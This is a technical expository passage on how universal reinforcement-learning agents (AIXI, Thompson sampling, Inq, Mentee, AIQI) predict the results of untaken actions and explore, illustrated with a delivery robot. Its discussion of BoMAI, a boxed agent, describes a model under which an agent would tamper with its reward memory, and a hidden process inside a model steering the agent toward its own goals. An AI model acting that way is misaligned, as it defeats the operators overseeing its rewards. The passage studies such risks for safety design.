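Now take any history $h$ in which the agent has followed $\pi$. Because $\nu$ copies $\xi$ along such a history, $\nu(h) = \xi(h)$. The posterior weight of the trap is

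$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu(h)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu(h) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi(h)} = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The history cancels out, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the trap has a weight of 0.91 on the first morning and still has a weight of 0.91 after a million trips, even though the robot may by then have estimated the success rate of corridor A accurately to several decimal places.

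This weight determines what the agent does. If the agent leaves the policy, the trap contributes a value of 0. The rest of the mixture has a weight of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, or 0.09, and can contribute at most that much even if every trip through B succeeds. If the agent keeps to the policy, the trap behaves like the original mixture, and the value is the expected value of corridor A under $\xi$. The agent therefore stays in A as long as it expects a value above 0.1. A robot whose parcels arrive 80 per cent of the time through A will never try B. It might leave if A became so unreliable that the expected value of staying was close to 0.

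Leike and Hutter deduce that for any computable policy, there is a version of AIXI whose value is arbitrarily close to that policy's in every environment. One version would do no better than a robot that always takes A. In pure prediction, by contrast, a system only watches a computable sequence, such as a repeating pattern of digits, and predicts what comes next. Changing the reference computer then changes the total number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter conclude that no such bound can hold for AIXI, because the bias in its prior can last indefinitely.

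The cancellation would also occur under a sensible prior, which would not give half its weight to such a trap. In any mixture, an environment that copies the mixture until the agent first deviates keeps its original weight, however small, for as long as the agent conforms. If the trap takes 20 bits to describe, its weight stays at about one in a million, which is too little to keep a robot out of a promising corridor. But the robot goes in because its prior gave the trap a low weight, since its trips through A gave it no evidence about the trap.

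### An agent that gives up too early

A Bayesian agent can also miss a better action even when it fears no trap. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example with two actions, which fits the delivery robot if the building is changed slightly.

Suppose each trip through corridor A earns a reward of 1/2. Corridor B is closed for building work. A trip through it earns 0 while it is closed and 1 once it has opened, after which it stays open. The robot can find out whether B is open only by going there. Its prior gives a probability of 1/2 to the work never ending. The other half is spread over possible opening times, with

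$$P(\text{B opens at step } i) = \frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$$

for $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ This makes 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, 1/24 for step 2, and so on. The discount factor is 0.9.

If the robot never tries B, its value is 0.5. Suppose instead that it tries B once, at step 0, and returns to A if B is closed. With probability 1/4 it finds B open and earns 1 on every trip from then on. Otherwise it earns nothing on this trip and 1/2 on each later one, which is worth $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The value of trying is

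$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875$$

This is more than 0.5, so a Bayesian agent does explore here, simply because exploring has the higher expected reward.

Now suppose the robot tries B at step 100 and finds it closed. This rules out every opening time up to step 100. The later times had a total prior probability of 1/204, against 1/2 for never. After rescaling, the robot gives a probability of 102/103 to the work never ending and 1/103 to all later opening times together. Cohen and colleagues then work out a generous upper limit on the value of another attempt, whenever it is made. They assume that the robot earns the maximum reward of 1 forever if B opens at all:

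$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455$$

Even this is below 0.5, so the robot never tries B again.

By the same calculation, a failure at any step from 9 onwards is enough to rule out further attempts, so it doesn't have to come as late as step 100. A more patient agent keeps trying for longer because one wasted trip is a smaller loss relative to future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.999, the calculation rules out further attempts only after a failure at step 999 or later, so patience delays the end of exploration in this example but does not prevent it.

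Suppose the building work in fact ends at step 200. The prior gives the following probabilities to B being open, for the robot with a discount factor of 0.9 that last tried it at step 100:

| Step | Robot's probability that B is open | Corridor B |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.01% | closed |
| 199 | 0.48% | closed |
| 200 | 0.48% | open |
| 1,000 | 0.87% | open |
| 10,000 | 0.96% | open |

The opening of the corridor doesn't affect the robot's estimate, because nothing changes in corridor A. The robot's probability that the other corridor is open rises slowly, only because more of the possible opening times have passed. It can never exceed 1/103, or 0.97 per cent, while another trip there would be worth making only if the probability were above 1/11. The robot therefore keeps using corridor A after the other corridor has opened, and loses half of the available reward on every trip. Its predictions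 about its own policy are perfect throughout, since it expects 1/2 from corridor A and receives 1/2.

The robot's reasoning is sound. If the prior correctly describes how often building work ends, the robot's policy gives the best average result over many such buildings, and the building where B opens at step 200 is one of the unlucky ones. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges that further exploration is not worth the risk. An agent that explores enough to learn everything would eventually find the open corridor, but if some mistakes are permanent, it would eventually make those too.

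Economists have studied the same pattern among people. In 1993 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined a self-confirming equilibrium as a situation where each player does what is best given their beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. The beliefs can still be wrong about how other players would respond to moves that nobody makes. For example, a firm may stay out of a market because it expects the established company to start a price war. If the established company would have tolerated a competitor, neither firm will learn this from experience.

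### What the prior decides

An agent's prior may favor a rival environment over the true one. Evidence eventually overcomes any finite advantage this gives the rival, provided the true environment makes better predictions along the agent's path. If the two make the same predictions there, as the safe and blocked buildings did, the advantage lasts forever.

AIXI's prior gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions. This has some merit, because a program that applies the same laws of mechanics to both corridors is shorter than one that adds an exception for corridor B. The prior therefore supplies the assumption that physical laws carry over from A to B.

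But which descriptions are short depends on the reference computer. Leike and Hutter show how much this choice can matter with a second construction, the indifference prior, for an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps. They alter the reference computer so that every program begins with $m$ extra bits, one for each step. When the agent has two actions, each bit determines whether the environment swaps them at that step. All combinations of bits are equally likely, so the agent cannot use an action's effect at one step to predict its effect at the next. The mixture then predicts the same rewards whichever action the agent takes, and every policy is optimal by the agent's own standard.

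Leike and Hutter acknowledge that this reference computer is unnatural, since it has no programs as short as the agent's lifetime. But the example shows that the agent relies on its prior even to apply what it learned from an action yesterday to the same action today. It relies on the prior even more for actions it has never taken.

### Models that save computation

Some proposed priors favour environments that have short descriptions and take little computation to simulate. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), a post on a proposed agent called BoMAI, uses such a preference to steer predictions that the data cannot test. BoMAI works in a sealed room with a human operator, who enters its rewards. It tries to maximise reward only within the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room, and it plans with the world model it currently considers most probable. In some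 episodes a human chooses the actions so that BoMAI can learn from the results.

The design has to deal with two models, one in which the reward is the number the operator enters and one in which it is the number the computer's memory holds a year later. They make the same predictions unless someone tampers with the memory, so a well-behaved agent would never produce data that distinguishes them. But an agent that planned with the second model would have a reason to arrange the tampering.

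Cohen's remedy is to reduce a model's prior weight by a factor $\beta$, slightly below 1, for each step of computation it needs per episode. The memory model has to simulate the outside world after the episode is over, so it should need more steps. With $\beta = 0.999$, an extra 1,000 steps would divide its weight by about 2.7, and an extra 10,000 would divide it by about 22,000. Since both models always fit the data equally well, the memory model's disadvantage would last.

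A commenter on the post pointed out that a preference for models that use little computation might also favour models that neglect untaken actions. Consider a model that accurately simulates the actions a human explorer might take, and one further action that is at least as good as any of those. For every other action, it returns an empty observation and a reward of zero. BoMAI will choose the further action because it appears to be the best. It never takes the neglected actions, so every result it sees will match the model's predictions. The model also uses less computation because it doesn't simulate those actions. Whatever process inside the model selects the further action then controls what BoMAI does. The commenter worried that this process might pursue a goal of its own, and thought it plausible that such a model could remain the most probable one forever.

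Cohen gave two answers. First, the penalty counts only the computation for actions that BoMAI takes, so a model gains nothing by skipping the others. Second, if the model uses an action's effects on the outside world to select which action to present as best, its reward predictions also depend on outside events, and Cohen's assumption about wasted computation rules out such a model. If the selection does not depend on those effects, the model cannot steer BoMAI towards them. The commenter accepted that the assumption covers the harmful versions.

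These answers address the danger Cohen had in mind, an agent that seeks influence outside its room, but they don't make the neglected predictions accurate. Under Cohen's way of counting, a model that returns zero for an untaken action is penalized no more than one that works out the true reward. The fast-program prior for which Leike proves convergence doesn't favour the accurate model either. It divides a program's weight by the time the program takes to produce the recorded results from the recorded actions, and doesn't count the program's running time on other actions.

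One objection to the assumption about wasted computation was that BoMAI needs to predict the operator, who may be thinking about what will happen after the episode. A model might have to simulate some of that future anyway, and then the memory model's extra work would not be wasted. Cohen replied that the argument requires only some of the work to be wasted, and expected this to hold even for approximate models.

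Another commenter doubted that the penalty was necessary. They argued that if the memory model ever led BoMAI to tamper with the memory, the two models would predict different results, and the wrong one would lose weight. This could happen only a finite number of times, so the tampering would eventually stop. The commenter added that a wrong model could still do lasting harm by predicting low rewards for actions that BoMAI never takes, unless the human explorer tried them. Cohen replied that he wanted a guarantee that did not depend on dangerous behaviour, whereas correcting the memory model by experience would mean letting BoMAI tamper with its memory at least once.

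Cohen described his aim as a proof with "off-policy predictions approaching their benign output without ever being tested". Such a proof has to get those predictions from the prior, which he later changed. The version published in 2020 drops the assumption about wasted computation and relies instead on one about how much memory models need. He and his co-authors examined the new assumption in experiments.

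## Exploration as a direct check, and its cost where mistakes are permanent

A floor plan can support a prediction about corridor B, but only a trip through B tests it directly. To check such predictions, an agent must sometimes take an action that does not look best, which is called exploration. The agent usually gives up some reward by doing this, but if corridor B ends at an open stairwell, the test may destroy the robot.

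### Random exploration

The simplest method, ε-greedy, usually takes the action that looks best, but takes a random one with a small probability ε. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, note that this is enough exploration in Markov decision processes, where an agent can return to the same states again and again. To make fewer and fewer mistakes, an agent has to lower ε over time, for example to $1/t$ at step $t$. It still explores infinitely often, because $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit.

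Random exploration can fail when an effect shows only rarely. Suppose a side door in corridor B is open only on trips 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and that going through it once would give the robot a perfect route from then on. If the robot takes B with probability $1/t$ on trip $t$, then over an unlimited number of trips the expected number of times it finds the door open is $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 1$, and the chance that it never does is 29 per cent.

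Exploring more often doesn't solve the problem in general. If the robot takes B with probability $1/\log_2 t$, a door that opens only on trips 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on gives the same sum and the same 29 per cent chance that the robot never finds it open. In a later paper on the dangers of exploration, Cohen and colleagues point out more generally that an environment can always contain events too rare for a given schedule to catch. With a constant ε, the robot would eventually find the door open, but it would keep making random mistakes forever.

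### What it means to become optimal

In 2011 Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined two standards for an agent that might be in any computable environment $\nu$. Write $V^*_\nu$ for the value of the best policy in $\nu$. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero:

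$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left[V^*_\nu(h_{<k}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<k})\right] \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

Suppose corridor A always delivers and B never does, and the robot takes B on trips 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It wastes only 20 of its first million trips, and the share of wasted trips keeps shrinking, so the robot meets the weak standard. It fails the strong standard because, with a discount factor of 0.9, its value is at least 0.1 below the best possible whenever it sets off down B.

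Both standards compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. If a robot falls down the stairwell on its first trip and earns nothing afterwards whatever it does, it is asymptotically optimal from then on, because no other policy would earn more. The standards therefore measure whether an agent has learned to make the best of its situation, however bad that situation is.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. A randomized policy has an advantage because it can keep exploring forever while lowering its probability of exploring towards zero.

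### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed a more selective method in 1933. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. In the version for general environments, it acts on each draw for its effective horizon, the number of steps that contain nearly all of its discounted future reward.

Thompson sampling would help the robot that stopped trying corridor B after step 100. When B opened at step 200, the robot would draw an environment in which B is open about once in 200 draws, and it would then check the corridor. The chance of drawing such an environment would rise over time, so the robot would eventually find B open.

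The method works because the posterior probability of the true environment does not go to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and learning about the best policy. If a false environment predicts a better outcome, the agent will eventually draw it and discover that the prediction was wrong. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best value goes to zero. They leave open whether the method meets the weak standard, though Cohen and colleagues later say it does.

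Thompson sampling does not meet the strong standard. In Leike and colleagues' counterexample, a shortcut that may or may not have opened lies two steps away. Whenever the agent draws an environment in which the shortcut is open, it completes both steps, even though turning back after the first would be better in the true environment. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent loses at least 0.045 in value each time, and this happens infinitely often.

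Thompson sampling can also do much worse than staying with a known good option. Suppose one corridor delivers 99 per cent of parcels, and one of 100 others delivers all of them while the rest deliver none, but the agent doesn't know which. Over 100 trips, a Bayesian agent that stays with the 99 per cent corridor loses about one parcel compared with the best choice, while an agent using Thompson sampling loses about 50 as it searches for the perfect corridor.

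Even then, it does not check every prediction. The agent tests an action only if that action belongs to the best policy in some environment it might draw. If a corridor is mediocre in all of these environments, the robot never enters it and may remain wrong about its exact value. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that in some classes of environment the method does not make off-policy predictions accurate.

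### Exploring for information

An agent can instead look for the actions from which it expects to learn most. It measures learning by how far its posterior would move if it saw a further stretch of history $h'$:

$$\text{IG}(h' \mid h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t}h') \log \frac{w(\nu \mid h_{<t}h')}{w(\nu \mid h_{<t})}$$

Before acting, the agent averages the information gain over the results it might see. Suppose the robot gives equal probability to the safe building, where 90 per cent of parcels sent through B arrive, and the blocked one, where none do. Its uncertainty is then one bit. The expected information gain is zero for a trip through A and 0.76 bits for a trip through B.

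BayesExp, an agent introduced by Lattimore and Hutter and later revised by Leike, uses this measure to decide when to explore. It starts a burst of exploration whenever the expected gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. If the prior has finite entropy, meaning that the agent starts with a finite number of bits to learn, the bursts become rarer. BayesExp is weakly optimal as long as its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

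Cohen, Catt and Hutter's 2019 agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner or Inq, meets the strong standard. At every step it considers "expeditions" of every length $m$, each planned to maximise expected information gain. It also considers continuing expeditions that it could have begun up to $m-1$ steps earlier. It takes the next action of an $m$-step expedition with probability

$$\rho = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, V^{\text{IG}}\right\}$$

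where $V^{\text{IG}}$ is the expedition's expected gain and $\eta$ is a constant that sets how readily the agent explores. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. With the remaining probability Inq takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Inq decides again at each step whether to continue. Completing a three-step expedition therefore takes three decisions, each with a probability of at most 1/36. This is slow, but it avoids the mistake that Thompson sampling makes in the shortcut example, where the agent has to finish whatever it starts. If Inq committed to long expeditions, its value would drop each time it began one.

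In the proof, the probability of exploring goes to zero because there is only a finite amount of information to gain. If even the most informative expedition would yield almost no new information, then every other course of action would yield almost none either. Inq's predictions therefore converge to the truth for all action sequences of any fixed length, including those it will not take. A Bayesian agent that stops exploring does not get this convergence from its own experience.

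The guarantee covers sequences that start from Inq's present situation, and it requires that Inq's planning horizon stays bounded over time. No program can run Inq on the class of all computable environments, so Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation with smaller classes, in simulated grids where the agent had to find a source of reward. It did about as well as BayesExp on both 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 grids. It did about as well as Thompson sampling on the smaller grid and better on the larger one, probably because the Thompson sampler moved at random instead of seeking out new cells when the environment it sampled placed the reward beyond its planning range of six steps.

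### Trying everything

An agent that meets the strong standard must be willing to try anything, over and over. Cohen and colleagues prove this in their paper on the dangers of exploration, under what they call the No Heaven assumption. They assume that no course of action in the true environment has a value that approaches 1, the highest possible, so the agent never gets nearly perfect rewards permanently.

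The "Try Everything" lemma applies to any situation that recurs infinitely often and that a program can recognise. For any computable plan and any number of steps $m$, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, carry out the plan for $m$ steps from that situation infinitely many times.

Suppose instead that the robot passes corridor B forever but enters it only seven times. Now imagine a second building that is identical to the real one until the robot enters B for the eighth time, after which every reward is 1. Adding a counter to a program that describes the real building gives a program that describes the second, so the second building is also a computable environment. The robot never enters B an eighth time, so its behavior and history are the same in both buildings. But in the second building, the best value is 1 each time the robot passes B, while the robot's own value stays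 below 1 by some fixed amount. The robot is therefore not strongly optimal there, which contradicts the assumption that it is strongly optimal in every computable environment. The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of attempts.

The argument extends to a longer plan of $m$ steps one step at a time. If the robot carries out the first $m-1$ steps infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step from completing the plan, and an imagined building can have the perfect rewards just beyond that last step.

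The imagined building is the counterpart of the trap in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, where the agent could not rule out that leaving its policy would be ruinous. Here the agent can't rule out that one more attempt would be perfect, and it must try in order to meet its guarantee. Cohen and colleagues recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he couldn't settle the question.

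### Destruction or incapacity

The theorem follows quickly from the lemma. Let $E$ be any event, such as the robot's destruction. Say that $E$ is accessible infinitely often if there is a recognisable situation that keeps recurring, and a computable plan of $k$ steps which, whenever the agent starts it there, brings about $E$ with a probability above some fixed $\varepsilon$. By the lemma, the agent carries out this plan infinitely many times. After $n$ attempts that do not overlap,

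$$P(E \text{ has not happened}) \le (1-\varepsilon)^n \to 0.$$

With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If each approach to the stairwell has a 1-in-1,000 risk of a fall, the robot survives 1,000 approaches with probability 0.37 and 10,000 with probability 0.00005.

A weaker version of the theorem applies to weakly optimal agents. Such an agent has to repeat a plan infinitely often only if the situation occurs regularly, meaning in a share of all steps that stays above zero. The event then either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

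Cohen and colleagues leave "destruction" undefined because the theorem holds for every event. It could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything it observes. They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer cause its own destruction. They grant that this would be the wrong word for a chess program, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it had no way to destroy itself. As an example of how little ability self-destruction takes, they mention that mental hospitals keep pens from patients.

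The word "incapacitated" may overstate what the theorem proves. If someone puts a railing around the only stairwell, the robot may lose access to a fatal fall and still deliver every parcel. The definition also requires a fixed minimum risk, so a danger counts as inaccessible if its probability per attempt shrinks towards zero. The theorem sets no time limit for either outcome, and both could take longer than any real machine would last.

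### How much rests on the assumptions

The No Heaven assumption is fairly mild. It allows perfect rewards infinitely often, as long as they do not fill almost all of the agent's horizon from some point on. The assumption holds, for example, for a robot that can never deliver more than 90 per cent of its parcels. If there were a heaven and the agent reached it, it could stop exploring, because nothing it might find could offer more. Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq end up destroyed or incapacitated even without the assumption, because of how they explore. They need the assumption only to extend the result to every agent that meets the standard.

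The requirement that the agent become optimal in every computable environment matters more. The proof works only if those environments include the building with perfect rewards after the eighth attempt. A designer could avoid the lemma's conclusion by excluding such buildings, but would have to know in advance that the real building was not one of them. A Bayesian agent such as AIXI also avoids it, because it gives such buildings little weight and may stop exploring, but it is no longer guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment.

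Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the difficulty by assuming an ergodic environment, in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Leike and colleagues use a related condition, recoverability. It requires that if an agent follows the worst policy until step $t$ and then switches to the best one, it loses less and less from the delay as $t$ grows. Under this condition and some mild assumptions about discounting, Thompson sampling's average regret per step goes to zero.

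Without recoverability, no agent can guarantee sublinear regret. Suppose a robot must choose between two unmarked doors that lock behind it, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. Whatever rule it uses to choose, its regret grows in proportion to time under some arrangement of the doors. Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement, since the agent only has to do its best from wherever it ends up. But an agent that meets it has to explore the traps too, because, as Leike and colleagues put it, "they might contain hidden treasure".

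### When trying everything is still not enough

Some learning rules can fail even if the agent tries everything infinitely often. Armstrong, in *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies*, studies agents that estimate the value of one policy while following another, using the importance weights described earlier. The task is a finite Markov decision process that the agent repeats in episodes. At each state in episode $n$, the agent has some probability of following the policy it is evaluating, and otherwise follows a different one.

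His counterexample can be illustrated by a robot choosing between a lift, which takes one minute, and a ramp, which takes three. The policy to be evaluated chooses by coin toss, so its true average time is two minutes. In episode $n$ the robot follows this policy with probability $1/(n \log n)$ and otherwise takes the ramp, so it uses the lift more and more rarely but still infinitely often.

When it takes the lift, the weight is $n \log n$. Suppose this first happens in episode 1,000. That trip has a weight of about 6,900, while the 999 earlier trips by the ramp have a weight of about one half each, or 500 in total. The ordinary estimate, which divides by the number of episodes, jumps from 1.5 minutes to 8.4. The variant that divides by the total weight falls from 3 minutes to 1.1. Later trips by the ramp pull both estimates back, but the next trip by the lift shifts them again, so neither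 settles at two minutes.

Armstrong also proves that both estimates converge if the probability of following the evaluated policy is $1/\log n$ and that policy has some chance of reaching every state and action. This probability falls slowly, to about 14 per cent in episode 1,000 and 7 per cent in episode one million. In the counterexample, it is already down to 0.014 per cent in episode 1,000. The failure in the counterexample comes from the weights. A robot that kept a simple world model of this task would learn both costs from one trip by each route.

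### An agent that predicts returns

The universal agents discussed so far all predict what the environment will do. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), which instead predicts the return for each available action, meaning the total discounted reward the agent would collect over the next $H$ steps. Its hypotheses are rules for predicting returns from histories, and it weights them by Bayes' rule. It takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a constant probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

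Kim and Lee prove that, with probability 1, AIQI's value eventually stays within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the proof requires a $\tau$ of at most 0.001 and a prediction horizon of 66 steps.

Because AIQI never stops exploring at random, accurate on-policy predictions also limit its error about actions it rarely chooses. With two actions and $\tau = 0.001$, it takes each one with a probability of at least 1/2,000 at every step. Its error about the action it disfavours is therefore at most 2,000 times its average on-policy error, which goes to zero. For a sequence of actions, the factor is multiplied by 2,000 with each step, but it stays finite for any fixed length. The drawback is that AIQI never stops making random mistakes. It also carries out every short plan infinitely often by chance, so the argument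 for destruction or incapacity applies to it directly.

The proof needs a second condition, called a grain of truth: one of the agent's hypotheses must give the correct distribution of the agent's future returns. Those returns depend on how the agent will act, which depends on its predictions, so the hypothesis has to describe an agent that contains that same hypothesis. Theorists can satisfy this condition with reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that themselves consult the oracle. These oracles are idealised devices that ordinary computers do not have.

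The guarantee also fails if the data come from another policy. Suppose corridor B is excellent for a robot that leaves it by the lift, but the policy that produced the log nearly always left it by the ramp. AIQI would learn that trips through B bring low returns, which is true only if the robot keeps using the ramp. An agent with a world model could combine its predictions for B and the lift. Kim and Lee prove that in some cases AIQI would not get close to optimal on such data, even though some other policy would become optimal. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI becomes optimal whenever any policy can.

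### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues respond to their theorem by having a mentor explore in the agent's place. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to the mentor to learn, and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected reward. The mentor might be a person or an existing program. It needn't be an expert at the task, but people must be able to trust it not to do whatever they are worried about.

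Mentee has a prior over environments and another over the policies that the mentor might be following. It defers with probability

$$\beta(h_{<t}) = \sum_{m} \sum_{k<m} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)} \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\eta}{m} V^{\text{IG}}_{m,k}\right\}$$

Here $V^{\text{IG}}_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain by letting the mentor act for $m$ steps. The rule resembles Inq's, but it uses the information expected from the mentor's actions instead of from the most informative actions.

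If Mentee's horizon is bounded and its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, then with probability 1 its probability of deferring goes to zero, and its value in the long run is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position. The information still to be gained runs out, as it does for Inq, so Mentee's predictions about the mentor's policy become accurate. Its predictions about its own policy also become accurate, as any Bayesian agent's do. Since it picks the policy with the highest predicted value, it can't keep doing worse than the mentor. Always deferring would also match the mentor, but it would use up the mentor's time and could never do better.

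In the experiment, agents moved around a 10 × 10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three times in four. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps and had a higher average reward than the mentor, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. The last three explored until they fell into a trap. Only Mentee had access to the mentor, which gave it an advantage.

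Neither result covers actions that the mentor never takes. If the mentor always uses corridor A, handing over control reveals nothing about B. If Mentee's prior underrates B, Mentee may never go there and so miss a better route, which its guarantee allows. If the prior overrates B, Mentee will enter it on its own, and if B ends at a stairwell, Mentee will discover the error too late to avoid a fall. Cohen and colleagues state that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that poor generalisation could still lead it to destruction while it pursues reward.

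One alternative is to forbid such trips. Cohen and colleagues cite an agent designed by Kosoy that takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take it there. Its regret is finite as long as the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. That rule requires a finite set of states that the agent can observe fully, whereas in general environments the same history never occurs twice. Another alternative is to let the mentor veto dangerous actions, which Cohen and colleagues consider better if the mentor can recognise the danger. But a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not see the danger if an agent proposed it.

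The mentor's avoidance of the traps was evidence of where they were, but Mentee does not use it. Mentee updates its beliefs about the mentor's policy and about the environment separately, so it treats a cell that the mentor always avoids as no more dangerous than any other cell it has not seen.

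## When the choice of action carries information about the world

Mentee, the agent in the trap experiment, ignored the information in its mentor's choices. An agent that learns from a log of a person's actions can make the opposite mistake. The person may have chosen well because they knew something that isn't in the log. The recorded results then benefit from that knowledge, and an agent that takes the same action without it will get worse results than those in the log. Its prediction can be wrong even if the log contains the action thousands of times.

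### Seeing an action and taking it

Suppose a human operator drives the delivery robot and chooses each day between a lift and an outdoor ramp. The operator takes the ramp on every dry day, which is half of all days, and the lift on every wet day. On dry days, 95 per cent of parcels sent by the ramp arrive. On wet days the wheels would slip, and only 20 per cent would arrive. The log records the route and the result but omits the weather, so the ramp's success rate in the log is 95 per cent. A robot that took the ramp every day would have a much lower one:

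$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.575$$

The two figures answer different questions. Write $Y=1$ if the parcel arrives, $A$ for the route and $W$ for the weather. The conditional probability is the success rate on days when the ramp happens to be the chosen route:

$$P(Y=1 \mid A=\text{ramp}) = \sum_w P(Y=1 \mid \text{ramp}, w)\, P(w \mid \text{ramp})$$

The interventional probability is the success rate if someone sets the route to the ramp regardless of the weather:

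$$P(Y=1 \mid do(A=\text{ramp})) = \sum_w P(Y=1 \mid \text{ramp}, w)\, P(w)$$

The *do* notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. The formulas differ only in how they weight the weather. The operator takes the ramp only on dry days, so $P(\text{dry} \mid \text{ramp}) = 1$ and the result is 0.95. A robot that always takes the ramp meets dry and wet days equally often, so each has a weight of one half and the result is 0.575. Statisticians call the weather a confounder, or hidden common cause, because it went unrecorded and influenced both the operator's choice and the outcome.

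The usual checks miss this error. A model that predicts 95 per cent will pass a test on held-out trips, because the operator also made those trips on dry days. Importance weighting gives the same wrong answer. The operator took the ramp on half of all days, so each ramp trip has a weight of 2, and the estimate is $2 \times 0.475 = 0.95$.

Recording the weather helps if the log contains ramp trips in both wet and dry conditions. Suppose the operator had also taken the ramp on a tenth of wet days. Over 1,000 days, the log would contain 500 dry trips with 475 arrivals and 50 wet trips with 10 arrivals. The overall success rate would be 485 out of 550, or 88 per cent, but weighting dry and wet days equally would give the correct 57.5 per cent. The original log contains no ramp trips on wet days, so adding a weather column would still leave the missing-coverage problem.

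### The range that the log allows

Without the weather, an analyst can still work out limits on the ramp's true success rate. On half of all days the operator took the ramp and 95 per cent of parcels arrived, which contributes 0.475. On the other half, the operator took the lift, and the ramp's success rate could have been anything from 0 to 1. Those days contribute between 0 and 0.5. In general,

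$$P(Y=1, A=a) \;\le\; P(Y=1 \mid do(a)) \;\le\; P(Y=1, A=a) + P(A \ne a)$$

For the ramp, the range is 47.5 to 97.5 per cent. The lower limit is the success rate if the ramp would always fail on the days when the operator avoided it, and the upper limit is the rate if it would always work on those days. The misleading figure of 95 per cent is within the range because nothing in the log rules out that the operator avoided the ramp for a reason unrelated to whether it would work.

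The width of the range equals the share of days on which the operator did not take the ramp. As with actions missing from the log, more data from the same source does not narrow it. If the operator had taken the ramp on 99 per cent of days, the range would be one percentage point wide, and a hidden cause could distort the estimate only slightly.

These limits cannot show that one action is better than the other. Suppose 80 per cent of parcels sent by the lift arrive, so the lift's range is 40 to 90 per cent. The ramp's lower limit is at most 50 per cent, because the operator used the ramp on only half of the days. The lift's upper limit is at least 50 per cent, because the lift might have worked on every day when the operator used the ramp. The two ranges must then overlap or touch, and the same argument applies to any split of the days.

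Assuming that rain never improves the ramp's success rate narrows the range, because the rate is then at most 95 per cent. An experiment can narrow it further. If the robot tosses a coin each morning to choose its route, the weather no longer affects the choice, and about 8 or 9 parcels will go missing in 20 ramp trips, compared with the one expected from the log.

### Sequence models that take their own actions as evidence

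Some agents have no separate planner. A sequence model trained to predict the next item in recordings of an expert's actions and observations becomes such an agent when it carries out the actions it predicts. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analyse a resulting error that they call a delusion.

In the paper's smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. A model trained on recordings of the expert, without being told where the prize was, correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model chooses for itself, it can only pick at random, so it will find the frog half the time. But it predicts the prize with certainty after each choice, because it treats the choice as if the expert had made it.

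Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the observation that follows. The correct update after an expert's action is

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

and after the agent's own action it is

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ measures how strongly the choice of action indicates the hidden fact. It belongs in the update when the expert knew the fact but the agent acted without knowing it.

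Problems like the ramp log's are usually called observational confounding. Ortega and colleagues describe these delusions as unrelated to it, although both examples contain a hidden common cause. The ramp log lacks the information needed to predict the robot's success rate, whereas a delusion can occur even in a model with all the right probabilities, because the model uses them in the wrong update.

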